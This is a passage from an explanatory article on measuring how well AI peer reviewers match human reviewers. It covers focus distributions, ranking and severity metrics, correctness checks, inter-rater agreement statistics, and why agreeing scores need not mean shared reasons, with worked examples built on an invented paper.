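Here p and q are the two reviewers' shares for a category, and the sum runs over all categories. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. If one reviewer splits criticisms 50/50 between two categories, the divergence is 0.02 when the other splits them 60/40, 0.09 when the split is 70/30, and 0.14 when it is 75/25. The eight models' average divergence from the human reviews ranged from 0.081 for GPT-4o mini to 0.151 for DeepSeek-V3.

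Shin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o on human reviews. Its divergence fell to 0.022, and it criticised novelty about as often as people did. However, when they checked paper by paper whether each model's comments had the same labels as the human ones, this version did worst, with an F1 of 0.306 compared with 0.339 to 0.373 for the other eight models.

This can happen because a focus distribution adds up comments from all the papers. If human reviewers criticise the novelty of 20 papers in a hundred and a model criticises the novelty of a different 20, their novelty shares are the same even though they never criticise the same paper's novelty. The trained model may have learned mainly how often ICLR reviewers complain about novelty, and much less about which papers they complain about.

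Agreement on individual papers also depends on how common a label is. For weaknesses, the untrained models' average F1 was 0.835 on experiments but 0.126 on novelty. Nearly every review of a machine learning paper criticizes the experiments, so a model can match that label without detecting anything specific to the paper.

### Newer models and other systems

The novelty gap also appears in newer models. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which includes GPT-5.1 and Gemini models, found that human reviewers criticise novelty more heavily than models do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which used 19 narrower categories, found that complaints about writing quality made up a smaller share of every model's criticisms than of the human reviewers'. The difference was 5.3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 11.8 for GPT-5.4-mini.

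But these gaps depend on how developers build the reviewer, as well as on the underlying model. *PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 600 recent conference papers with reviews from five specialised AI systems, all running on fairly small models. Of the statements that human reviewers offered in support of their judgements, 9.5% were about clarity and 11.4% about novelty. For TreeReview, which breaks a review into a tree of questions, the shares were 26.3% and 13.0%, so it had neither gap. For each of the other four systems, the novelty share was between 6% and 9%, lower than for the humans.

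A system can also write about novelty without being critical. SEA, another of the five, called the work novel in 83% of its remarks about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers. Counting only how often each topic comes up would not show this difference, which is one reason to count praise and criticism separately, as Shin and colleagues did.

Researchers have had mixed success in bringing models' priorities closer to human ones. In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 focused on different terms from human reviewers. They tried several ways of making the reviews more similar, but according to *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, these did not work consistently for every model.

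It's also unclear whether the priorities should match. *Beyond Imitation* suggests that human reviewers often skip exhaustive technical checks because they lack time. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 28 of the scientists' comments praised AI reviewers for reading the code submitted with a paper. One scientist admitted to not doing this regularly because it would take too long. A model trained to match human priorities would also learn to neglect the checks people have no time for. But human reviewers give novelty more attention than models do, despite the time pressure.

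### Ratings and themes at ICLR 2026

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared ratings and priorities on the same papers. They took 100 rejected ICLR 2026 submissions, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as orals, which are talks reserved for a small minority of papers. They matched the three groups by topic so that differences between fields would not distort the results. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and without web access.

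| Reviewer | Median rating, rejected | Median rating, poster | Median rating, oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none gave orals significantly higher ratings than posters. The human ratings separated all three groups. Gemini's ratings were higher than the humans' in all three groups, while GPT-5.4 and Claude closely matched the humans on rejected papers and posters but rated orals lower.

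The human reviewers had some advantages in this test. Their ratings had helped decide which papers became orals, so some relationship between the two was guaranteed. Each paper's human score was also an average of several ratings and could take values such as 5.33, while each model gave a single rating, restricted to even numbers from 0 to 10. Averaging several reviews from each model would have made the comparison fairer. The published test statistics for accepted against rejected papers fit a sample of 150 better than one of 300, so these tests may not have covered every paper.

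To compare priorities, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez turned each weakness into an embedding and used an algorithm to group similar ones into 14 themes. Human and model reviews shared several of the main themes, including thin experimental evidence, weak theory and unclear writing. Criticisms of missing or weak comparisons with baselines were more common in the model reviews, while human reviewers complained more often that authors had not analysed how much computing power their methods needed. Human reviewers may care more about this because they might want to run the methods themselves.

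These averages show little about any one review. In the invented example, both reviews mention the missing baseline, but only the model's includes a question about compute use.

The 14 themes are also a rough guide, because no number of groups was clearly best and some themes are research topics, such as attacks on secure systems, rather than kinds of fault. Two themes concern novelty, but Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez do not list novelty among the main differences between people and models. The newer models may have partly closed the gap that Shin and colleagues found, or the themes may be too broad to show that gap.

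### The order of the list

Focus distributions ignore order, which matters to authors who read a review from the top. Average precision, a measure that researchers developed for search engines, takes order into account. To calculate it, go down the machine's list and stop at each criticism that matches a human one. At each stop, work out the precision of the list so far. Then add up these figures and divide by the number of human criticisms, R:

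average precision = (1 / R) × Σ (matches in the first k criticisms / k)

The sum includes only the positions k with a match. In the invented example, the only strict match is M1, at the top of the model's list, so average precision is (1/4) × (1/1) = 0.25. If the model had put the same criticism last, average precision would be (1/4) × (1/6), or about 0.04. Coverage would be 25% and precision 17% in both cases. Under the lenient rule, the matches are at positions 1 and 3, so average precision is (1/4) × (1/1 + 2/3) = 0.42.

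Average precision is higher when a machine lists shared criticisms first, whatever they are and whatever order the human put them in. If the model had opened with the unreadable colours and missed everything else, it would also have scored 0.25. Comparing the machine's order with the human's is rarely practical, because reviewers share so few criticisms. If a second reviewer covers a quarter of a list of nine, there are only about two shared criticisms to compare.

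Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues tested whether reviewers put serious faults before minor ones. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to extract the faults from each review, discard invalid ones and label the rest critical or minor. A critical fault has a weight w of 2 and a minor one a weight of 1. The score then discounts each fault by its position p in the review:

score = Σ w / log₂(p + 1)

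Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues divide this score by the score the same faults would get in the best possible order, so a perfectly ordered list gets 1. The human reviews averaged 0.975 and the five AI systems between 0.967 and 0.984. They conclude that ranking faults is a solved problem for modern models.

The invented example suggests otherwise. Under their rules, a fault is critical if fixing it would take new experiments, so H1, H2 and H3 would all be critical and H4 minor.

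| Faults, in the order raised | Score |
|---|---|
| H1, H2, H3, H4 | 1.00 |
| H2, H3, H1, H4 (leak third) | 1.00 |
| H4, H1, H2, H3 (colours first) | 0.88 |
| Random order, on average | 0.96 |
| M1, M2, M3, M4, M6 (the model's list without the invalid M5) | 1.00 |

Putting the unreadable colours first is the worst order for the human's four faults, and it still scores 0.88. Random orders of the same faults average 0.96, only slightly below the published averages. In a worked example by Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues, a reviewer who alternates between minor and critical faults, starting with a minor one, scores 0.864. The random average depends on the mix of faults, and would be about 0.92 for two critical and two minor ones. The real reviewers may well have done better than chance, but it is hard to say by how much without knowing what random orders of their own lists would have scored.

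The model's list gets a perfect score of 1 even though it omits the leak, because the calculation includes only the faults a reviewer raised. A reviewer who found only minor faults would also get 1.

The severity labels are also uncertain. When 15 experienced researchers labelled faults from 25 papers, their agreement with Gemini had a kappa of only 0.33. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues point out that every pair of labels was within one step, which is always true on a two-level scale. They also found that about 93% of the critical faults raised by people were in methods and experiments and almost none were in clarity, with similar results for the best-aligned system, DeepReview. This similarity is partly due to the instructions given to Gemini, which associated critical faults with methods and experiments and minor ones with presentation.

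The good results for ordering therefore don't conflict with the gaps in focus. A reviewer that never criticises novelty can still put its most serious experimental objections first, so it would do well on the ordering test and badly on a comparison of focus distributions.

### Weighting faults by severity

Coverage treats all the human's criticisms alike, so missing the leaked test data costs a machine no more than missing the unreadable colours. Researchers can instead give each human criticism a weight w and calculate

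severity-weighted coverage = total weight of the covered criticisms / total weight of all the criticisms

Suppose a fatal flaw has a weight of 4, a major one 2 and a minor one 1. The human's four criticisms then have weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 9.

| Reviewer | Human criticisms covered | Coverage | Severity-weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, strict rule | H3 | 25% | 2/9 (22%) |
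| Model, lenient rule | H3, H4 | 50% | 3/9 (33%) |
| Second human expert | H1 | 25% | 4/9 (44%) |

Under the strict rule, the second expert now scores twice as high as the model, because the expert's only match was the fatal flaw. Accepting the doubtful match between H4 and M3 also makes less difference, because the colours are weighted so lightly.

The weights are hard to justify, though, because there is no natural way to decide how many major flaws equal one fatal flaw. If the fatal flaw had a weight of 20, the model's strict figure would fall to 8% and the second expert's would rise to 80%. Any set of weights also lets a machine make up for a missed fatal flaw by finding enough smaller ones. Researchers can avoid this by reporting fatal flaws separately, which here would show that the model missed the only one.

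Weighting weaknesses by seriousness may have a modest effect on real data. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 covered a larger share of essential weaknesses than of minor ones. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 for their three levels of seriousness would raise its overall coverage from about 33% to 37%.

Severity-weighted coverage uses only the human's view of how serious each fault is. A machine that raised the leak but called it a small point to clarify would still earn all four points. To measure agreement on severity, researchers need to know how serious each reviewer considers the same fault, but many reviewers don't say.

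### True remarks with the wrong weight

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged severity directly, and it was their most common complaint about the AI reviewers. Of 260 comments describing weaknesses, 54 said the AI had ignored what is normal in the field, and another 46 said its demands were too harsh or went beyond the scope of the paper. Together these make up 38% of the comments.

One of the papers reported a measurement from LHCb, a particle physics experiment at CERN. GPT-5.2 wrote that outsiders could not reproduce the analysis. The physicists had fixed some parameters using simulations, and the paper didn't include their values or a runnable version of the statistical model. The scientist who assessed this criticism agreed that the information was missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internal and journals don't expect authors to publish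 it except in special cases.

GPT-5.2 was right about what the paper left out, and Kim and colleagues say the same request would be legitimate in some other fields. But GPT-5.2 mistakenly treated normal practice as a serious fault. The AI reviewers could list only five criticisms, so this one took a place that could have gone to a problem the authors were able to fix.

The comments don't show how often this happens, because scientists chose whether to write them and knew which reviews were by AI. Kim and colleagues also did not do a similar count for human reviewers, who can be too harsh as well.

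The scientists' ratings are more favourable. They scored the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper. The figures below are averages over papers.

| Reviewer | Mean significance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.53 |
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 1.39 |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 1.30 |

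All three models scored significantly higher than the best human reviewer. This is consistent with the complaints about harshness, because the ratings measure how much a fault matters, while the complaints are about reviewers who made a fault sound worse than it was. A reviewer can mostly pick important faults and still exaggerate some of them. Even if each of the 100 complaints concerned a different one of the roughly 1,400 ratings of AI criticisms, they would have affected only about 7% of them.

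Some of the AI reviewers' lead probably comes from their instructions to stop at five criticisms and leave out minor ones. Suppose a person and a model agree entirely about a paper's ten faults, five of which deserve a 2 and five a 1. The person lists all ten and averages 1.5, while the model lists the top five and averages 2. Kim and colleagues argue that averaging within each paper deals with the difference in length. This stops long reviews from dominating the overall figure, but minor points still lower each long review's own average. The published averages are still informative for authors, who have to read whatever the reviewer sends.

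Scientists judged the faults that only AI reviewers raised to be slightly less important than those that human reviewers also raised. Among the correct AI criticisms, they gave the top significance rating to 63.5% of those that matched a human criticism and 57.6% of those that did not. They therefore considered more than half of the correct points missing from the human reviews well worth raising.

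Kim and colleagues later built a public review service and tried to reduce exaggeration in its reviews. The service checks its severity ratings against the limitations already stated in the paper. Authors can also dispute a criticism, and the AI then defends or withdraws it. These disputes should help when authors can correct the model's mistakes about the norms of their field, but they could also let authors persuade the model to withdraw a serious objection.

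### Who sets the scale

Experts often disagree with each other about severity. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists rating the same criticism on a three-level scale of significance chose the same level about 60% of the time. A model that disagrees with one expert about how much a fault matters may therefore agree with another.

A written rule can make severity labels more consistent, but someone has to choose the rule. Fichtl and colleagues judged severity by whether a main claim would lack support. *PRISM* bases it more on what it would take to fix the fault, so a fault that needs new experiments is critical and one that needs a change of wording is minor. Different rules can give different labels. A misprinted dose in a medical paper takes seconds to correct and may not affect the conclusions, but it could harm a patient if a doctor relied on it. In the invented example, the *PRISM*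 rule gives the single random seed and the leaked test data the same severity, although the human reviewer considered only the leak fatal.

A field's norms are another possible standard, and the natural one for an editor deciding whether to publish a particular paper. The LHCb authors could hardly release material that their collaboration keeps private. But a norm can be bad. Someone who thinks physicists should publish enough for outsiders to repeat their analyses might say that GPT-5.2 judged the severity correctly and that the field's norm is wrong. An expert who has worked under the norm for years may be less likely than an outsider to question it.

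Researchers who compare severity can at least show how much the choice of expert matters by calculating the result with each expert's weights. Suppose the second expert in the invented example thinks the leak affected only a handful of test examples and gives it a weight of 1 instead of 4. The weights now add up to 6, and the model's severity-weighted coverage rises from 22% to 33%, although its review has not changed. The authors could settle that disagreement by removing the leaked examples and rerunning the test, but no such test would settle the disagreement about LHCb, because both sides accept that the parameters are missing from the paper.

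## Groundedness and correctness

In the LHCb case, the expert thought GPT-5.2 had exaggerated the importance of some missing details, but the details really were missing. M5 in the invented example is a plainer mistake, since the code that the model said was missing is in the appendix. Counting matches would not expose this mistake, because M2, M4 and M6 also match nothing on the human's list, and all three could be right.

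### Four separate properties

A criticism is specific if it names a particular part of the work and a particular fault. It is grounded in the text if it is based on something stated in the work and points to it. It is correct if the fault exists, and supported if the reviewer gives enough evidence for a reader to accept it. These four properties are easy to confuse because careful reviewers' criticisms usually have all of them.

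| Criticism | Specific | Grounded in the text | Correct | Enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5: the authors have not released their code | Yes | No | No | No |
| M5, quoting a sentence that promises the code "soon" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| M6: the discussion of related work is thin | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| H1, stated without details | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| H1, listing the test examples that leaked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

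The second row is the most misleading because the quoted sentence is real but cannot show that something is missing from the paper. To establish that, a reviewer has to look everywhere it might be, including the appendix.

M6 is too vague for anyone to prove it wrong. Such vagueness may explain an odd result in *Sem-Detect* (2026), a study of how to recognise AI-written reviews. Human reviews averaged 0.32 false claims each, while the averages for different AI models ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. One explanation the study offers is that the models commented more cautiously and engaged with the papers more superficially.

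### Tying criticisms to claims

In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) studied groundedness by identifying which of a paper's claims each criticism disputes. They used 60 reviews of 41 rejected NeurIPS submissions, whose public versions are unrevised. GPT-4o extracted the claims from each paper. Researchers marked the passages in each review that disputed a claim, then chose the disputed claims from GPT-4o's list or added any it had missed. A claim counted as disputed only if the criticism clearly questioned its truth or accuracy, without relying on some other claim. The researchers also rated how well founded they thought each criticism was.

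They marked 168 criticisms and could tie 120 of them (71%) to at least one claim. In the invented example, H1 disputes the claim that the new method beats older ones. M6 disputes nothing the authors wrote, and M5 would dispute a claim only if the authors had said they released their code.

A criticism without a target can still be valuable. Ou and colleagues give missing experiments and missing related work as examples, but they left such criticisms out of their study. A reviewer can also dispute a claim that the paper does make and be wrong, so having a target doesn't make a criticism correct.

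Even experts found the linking hard. When five researchers independently worked through the same five reviews, the average F1 between their exact choices of claims was only 0.29. They agreed even less about whether the criticisms were well founded, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.2 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Ou and colleagues also gave four models that are now old (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1) claims that human reviewers had disputed, and asked them to find a weakness in each. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified more than 80% of their criticisms as different from the human's objection to the same claim, and fewer than 10% as the same. As Ou and colleagues point out, a different criticism is not necessarily wrong, though many of these were generic and some were denials that the paper discussed the claim at all.

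### Looking for false premises

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) checks truth more directly. It classes a criticism as "misinformed" if the criticism is incorrect or has a false premise, and a reviewer's question as misinformed if the paper already answers it. Asking "Have the authors released their code?" would therefore be as misinformed as M5.

People can rate a bare assertion such as M5 directly, but many criticisms are arguments, and some of their premises go unstated. Suppose the model had written that nobody can reproduce the results because the authors have not released their code. Ryu and colleagues would check this as follows:

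1. A language model writes out the argument, including anything the reviewer left unsaid. Here the first premise is that the authors have not released their code. The second, unstated, is that nobody can reproduce the results without it.
2. The model translates the argument into formal logic, and a separate program checks that the conclusion follows from the premises. If it doesn't, the model tries again.
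3. The model translates the formal version back into ordinary language and checks that it still represents what the reviewer meant. Steps 1 to 3 can repeat up to ten times.
4. People rate the truth of each premise from 1 to 5. A premise that scores 1 or 2 is false, and a single false premise makes the whole argument misinformed.

The logic program is meant to make every necessary premise explicit, but it cannot check whether a premise is true. Here the first premise is false, and the second is debatable because a good enough description of the method might replace the code.

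Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours checking 657 points from human reviews of 40 ICLR papers and found that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. A human reference critique is therefore likely to contain some false criticisms, and a machine that repeats them will score matches for them.

The rule is strict, though, because one false premise is enough to make an argument fail. The 422 arguments in the study had about four premises each. If every premise had a 4% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 15% of the arguments would fail. A false premise also may not matter to the criticism. If the human had added to H2 that every other paper in the field uses five seeds, one counterexample would make H2 misinformed, but using a single seed would still be a problem.

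### The missing correction that was there

In Kim and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a paper that projected future air pollution in China using data from CMIP6, an international set of climate models. Claude objected that the paper had not corrected for the models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions. As evidence, it quoted a sentence explaining how the paper calculated future concentrations.

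The argument has three premises:

- CMIP6 models underestimate this kind of pollution in places such as East Asia (true).
- The authors used CMIP6 data (true).
- The authors did not correct for the underestimate (false).

The scientist who assessed the criticism pointed to eight lines of the paper, including an equation, that describe adjusting the modelled concentrations to match measurements from 2012 to 2017. Claude's quotation was genuine and its general worry was sound. Anyone who checked only the quotation would probably have accepted the criticism.

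In 37 of their 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, the scientists described this kind of mistake. Kim and colleagues blame these mistakes on how the models handle long material. When an AI reviewer has too much to read, it summarises what it has read so far and can lose details.

### How often reviewers were right

The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct, then judged significance and evidence only for those that passed. They had to reject a criticism if any part of its main point was wrong or unclear, or if they had the slightest doubt. M6 might therefore fail for being vague even if the discussion of related work is thin.

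| Reviewer | Correct | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 89.5% | 50.2% |

A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, got the highest significance rating and had enough evidence. Although all three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human, GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests significantly more often than that reviewer's. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on the combined measure. The comparison is demanding because the scientists chose the best human reviewer of each paper after reading the reviews.

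Of 442 ratings of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 384 were "correct", 260 of those also had the highest significance, and 259 of those also had enough evidence. Of 1,139 ratings of the top-rated humans' criticisms, 1,066 were "correct", 570 of those also had the highest significance, and 544 of those also had enough evidence. In both groups, most of the excluded ratings fell short on significance and almost none on evidence. Part of GPT-5.2's lead therefore probably comes from the limit of five criticisms.

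The evidence figures leave out every criticism that failed the first test, including the one about air pollution. GPT-5.2's 97.1% therefore doesn't mean that it is nearly always right when it offers quotations and detailed comments.

Other studies give very different error rates, mostly because they count different things as errors.

| Criticisms | What counts as an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
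| Kim and colleagues, AI reviewers | Main point wrong, unclear or doubtful | 14–18% |
| Kim and colleagues, top- and lowest-rated humans | The same | 8–21% |
| Ryu and colleagues, human-written weaknesses | Incorrect, or at least one false premise | 15% |
| *PaperCritic*, human and AI | Premises false or uncertain | 45% |
| *PremiseCheck*, human and AI, natural sciences | Factual error about the paper | 2.5% |
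| *PremiseCheck*, human and AI, language processing | Factual error about the paper | 4.8% |

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures, and it counted only statements about a paper that the paper does not support. Its natural-science comments came from Kim and colleagues' study, and many of those the scientists had marked incorrect were errors of judgement, such as an unreasonable request. GPT-5.5 used the scientists' written explanations to separate the factual errors from the rest, and two researchers who repeated the task largely agreed with its sorting. The comments on language-processing papers also had a median length of only 17 words, so each had fewer chances to contain an error.

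*PaperCritic* used GPT-5.4 to label 23,215 criticisms of ICLR submissions and counted a criticism as sound only if its premises were clearly correct. The 45% not counted as sound therefore include criticisms that GPT-5.4 was merely unsure about.

### How far experts agree about correctness

Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study. They agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which came to 0.82. Its formula is the same as kappa's except for p_e, the agreement expected by chance. Kappa treats the raters as if they might be guessing on every item, at their usual rates. When nearly everything gets the same label, guesses would often coincide, so p_e is high. Kilem Gwet's statistic assumes that raters guess only on hard cases, and it treats lopsided ratings as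 a sign that few cases are hard. If π is the average share of criticisms that the raters call correct, then for two categories

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

A π of 0.89 reproduces the published kappa and AC1. For kappa, expected chance agreement (p_e) is 0.89² + 0.11² = 0.804, so kappa is (0.858 − 0.804) / 0.196 = 0.28. For AC1, p_e is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.196, so AC1 is (0.858 − 0.196) / 0.804 = 0.82.

The usual label for an AC1 of 0.82, "almost perfect" agreement, is too generous here. Two raters who each called 89% of criticisms correct at random would agree 80.4% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.76.

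When one scientist rejected a criticism as wrong, the second also rejected it only about 35% of the time, according to an estimate from the published figures that assumes both rejected criticisms at the same rate. The estimate is about 54% for AI criticisms (kappa 0.47) and about 20% for human ones (kappa 0.12). Perhaps the models' mistakes were more clear-cut, such as saying a correction was missing when it was in the paper, while experts could disagree about the humans' mistakes.

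Agreement was weaker on significance, at 59.9% with an AC1 of 0.44. Most of the filtering was based on significance, so the combined measure depends heavily on the judgement experts agreed on least.

### What an unmatched criticism should count as

About 74% of the AI criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study matched something in the human reviews, but a match was not a good sign of correctness. The scientists rated 84.4% of the matched criticisms and 81.8% of the unmatched ones correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were also almost equally well supported by evidence.

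Nearly 16% of the matched criticisms were therefore not correct. Some of these may have been false matches, which would also hide part of any real difference between the groups. But two reviewers can easily misread a paper in the same way. Suppose the second expert in the invented example had also overlooked the appendix and complained that the code had not been released. M5 would then be a match, and this shared mistake would raise the model's coverage of that expert's review from 33% to 50% and its precision from 17% to 33%.

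Researchers could treat every matched criticism as correct and every unmatched one as wrong. A rough estimate from the published figures is that, out of 100 AI criticisms, they would wrongly accept about 12, wrongly reject about 21, and classify the other 67 correctly. Assuming that every criticism is correct would get about 84 right.

Rewarding a model for matching reference criticisms can also make it a worse reviewer. In *PaperCritic*, researchers trained a small model with a reward that combined coverage of good reference criticisms with the quality of the model's own criticisms. On test papers, 47% of its criticisms were sound and raised a substantial concern about a main claim. When they replaced the quality part of the reward with one for matching the reference, that share fell to 22%, and coverage fell from 51% to 48%.

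An unmatched criticism should therefore count as unchecked until someone compares it with the work. Checking every one is expensive, but a random sample will do for an estimate. If 82 out of 100 sampled criticisms turn out to be correct, the true share is probably within about eight percentage points of 82%. Researchers should sample the matched criticisms as well and combine the results:

share correct = share matched × share of those correct + share unmatched × share of those correct

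With Kim and colleagues' figures, this gives 0.74 × 0.844 + 0.26 × 0.818, or about 84%.

People still have to do most of this checking. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how likely each comment was to be correct, one comment at a time. When they compared ratings for pairs of comments, one with a factual error and one without, the comment with the error had the lower rating in only 63% to 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

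In the invented example, suppose someone checks the model's list against the paper and finds that M1 to M4 are correct and M5 is false. M6 can't be judged without more detail about what is missing from the discussion of related work. At least four of the six criticisms are then correct, although the model's precision against the first expert's review was only 17%.

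## The same verdict for different reasons

Scores are much easier to compare than criticisms, but a model that consistently gives papers the same scores as human reviewers may not be finding the same faults.

### The argument from scores to reasons

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A reviewer's verdict depends on the faults the reviewer found and how much weight each one got.
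2. The model's verdicts agree with a human's across many works.
3. So the model finds the same faults as the human.

The first premise is roughly right. An appendix to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the study of judges that write a critique before choosing between two answers, describes an ideal judgement in much the same way. It lists the qualities that matter, such as accuracy or politeness, and gives each a weight that depends on the case. For a paper scored out of 10, this might be

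score = 10 − (weight of fault 1 + weight of fault 2 + …)

But this premise only supports inferring scores from faults, and the conclusion requires inferring faults from scores. In the invented example, the human might have taken off 2.5 points for the leaked test data, 1.5 each for the single seed and the missing baseline, and 0.5 for the colours. The model might have taken off one point for each of its six criticisms, which also gives a score of 4. If a paper had 12 faults, each worth one point, a reviewer who found any six of them would give it a 4. There are 924 such sets, and for each one, the remaining six faults form another set with no overlap.

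The inference can also fail in the other direction. Reviewers may share criticisms and still score a paper very differently, which is one possible reading of the Unjournal's forest paper.

Two reviewers' scores can agree across hundreds of papers even when their reasons differ, because different faults tend to turn up in the same papers. Authors in a hurry may run their experiments with one seed and also skip the strongest baseline. One reviewer could then mark the paper down for the single seed and the other for the missing baseline. Agreement across hundreds of papers still looks like stronger evidence of shared reasons than a match on one paper, which could easily be luck, but faults that occur together could also explain it.

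### Two reviewers with no criticism in common

Suppose reviewer A notices only whether a paper used a single random seed, and reviewer B notices only whether it left out the strongest baseline. Each gives a 4 to papers with the fault and a 7 to the rest. They review 100 papers:

| | Baseline missing (B gives 4) | Baseline included (B gives 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Single seed (A gives 4) | 28 | 12 |
| Several seeds (A gives 7) | 12 | 48 |

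A and B give the same score to 76 of the 100 papers. Correlation does not change when someone stretches or shifts a scale, so their scores correlate exactly as strongly as the two faults do. Writing X and Y for the faults and P for the share of papers that have them,

correlation = [P(X and Y) − P(X)P(Y)] / √[P(X)(1 − P(X)) × P(Y)(1 − P(Y))]

The correlation between A's and B's verdicts is (0.28 − 0.16) / 0.24, or 0.5. Ratings of the same paper by two of the Unjournal's experts correlated at 0.43. Yet A and B never make the same criticism, even on the 28 papers that both mark down.

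The faults don't even have to be closely linked if each reviewer looks for several. Say A looks for five faults and B for five others, all equally common and equally weighted, and any two of the ten correlate at only 0.3. For k faults each and a correlation of r between any two, the total scores correlate at

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With k = 5 and r = 0.3, this is 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68. Adding up many weak signs of a careless paper gives a good measure of carelessness, and two people can do that with entirely different signs.

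Agreement on scores is still some evidence of shared reasons, because reviewers who find the same faults will usually agree. The strength of that evidence depends on how often reviewers with different reasons would also agree. Suppose high agreement appears in 90% of cases where reasons are shared and 60% of cases where they are not. Someone who thought shared reasons were 50% likely should then raise that estimate to only 60% after seeing high agreement.

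The agreement between A and B also depends on the faults continuing to occur together. If authors learned that A marks papers down for using a single seed, and they all ran several, A would give every paper a 7 while B would still give 40 of them a 4.

### Lucky preferences

A judge choosing between two answers can also be right by guessing. If it found the real reason in 60% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest, it would choose correctly 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices would be luck. In mathematics, where an answer can be almost any number, guessing hardly ever works.

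*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found this contrast in real models. On a standard set of maths problems, models very rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. The researchers then turned to HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare two chatbot answers and explain their preferences. They counted a model's critique as flawed if it was too unlike the human one. Among cases where the model had chosen the answer people preferred, the critique was flawed in 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised judge. (The paper's introduction gives a rougher range of 20–30%.)

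In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. The human preferred answer A because answer B contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. The model also preferred A, but it praised A's structure and wrote that both answers were factually correct.

Guessing alone would produce figures of about this size. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 82% of the HelpSteer3 cases. If it either knew the reason or guessed at random, its lucky guesses would be about as frequent as its wrong ones, so 18 / 82, or 22%, of its correct choices would have been lucky. The same calculation gives 54% for the small judge, which is a worse fit, so random guessing only roughly describes what these models do.

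"Flawed" here means different from the human critique, so a valid reason that the human didn't give could count as flawed. The researchers checked the measure on 49 cases they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right label in 45 of them when it compared critiques with the human critique's main points, but in only 36 when it had no human critique to compare. That is reassuring, but 49 cases are too few to show how often a good alternative reason fails the test.

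When a model chose the wrong answer, its critique was almost always also flawed. Different verdicts are therefore much better evidence of different reasons than matching verdicts are of shared reasons. This is partly to be expected, since critiques that argue for different answers seldom resemble each other.

### Rationale consistency

A month later, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), another team at Alibaba, published a measure designed for this problem, which they call rationale consistency. They took 250 HelpSteer3 cases from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and engineering, and languages other than English. Three people had commented on each case. GPT-5 turned their comments into a single checklist of specific faults, leaving out praise, vague remarks and points on which the three conflicted. The researchers inspected 93 checklists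 and found them faithful. They kept only cases with three to seven faults, and the average was 4.4.

Each model had to list five reasons, most important first, and then choose an answer. Another language model compared the two lists and scored each possible match from 0 for a missing or merely generic point to 1 for the same point with the same key details. For N cases,

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S / n)

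Here n is the number of human reasons in a case and S is the highest total score of any one-to-one pairing. This is coverage with partial credit. In the invented example, H3 and M1 would score 1. H4 and M3, which concern the same figure but different faults, might score 0.25. Consistency would then be 1.25 / 4, or 31%, between the strict coverage of 25% and the lenient coverage of 50%.

One case is a request for advertisements for "Tips", with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and the instruction "count limit 100". The human experts preferred answer B, as did OpenAI's o3-mini and the larger o3.

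| Fault on the human checklist | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out playing in advance | Missed | Found |

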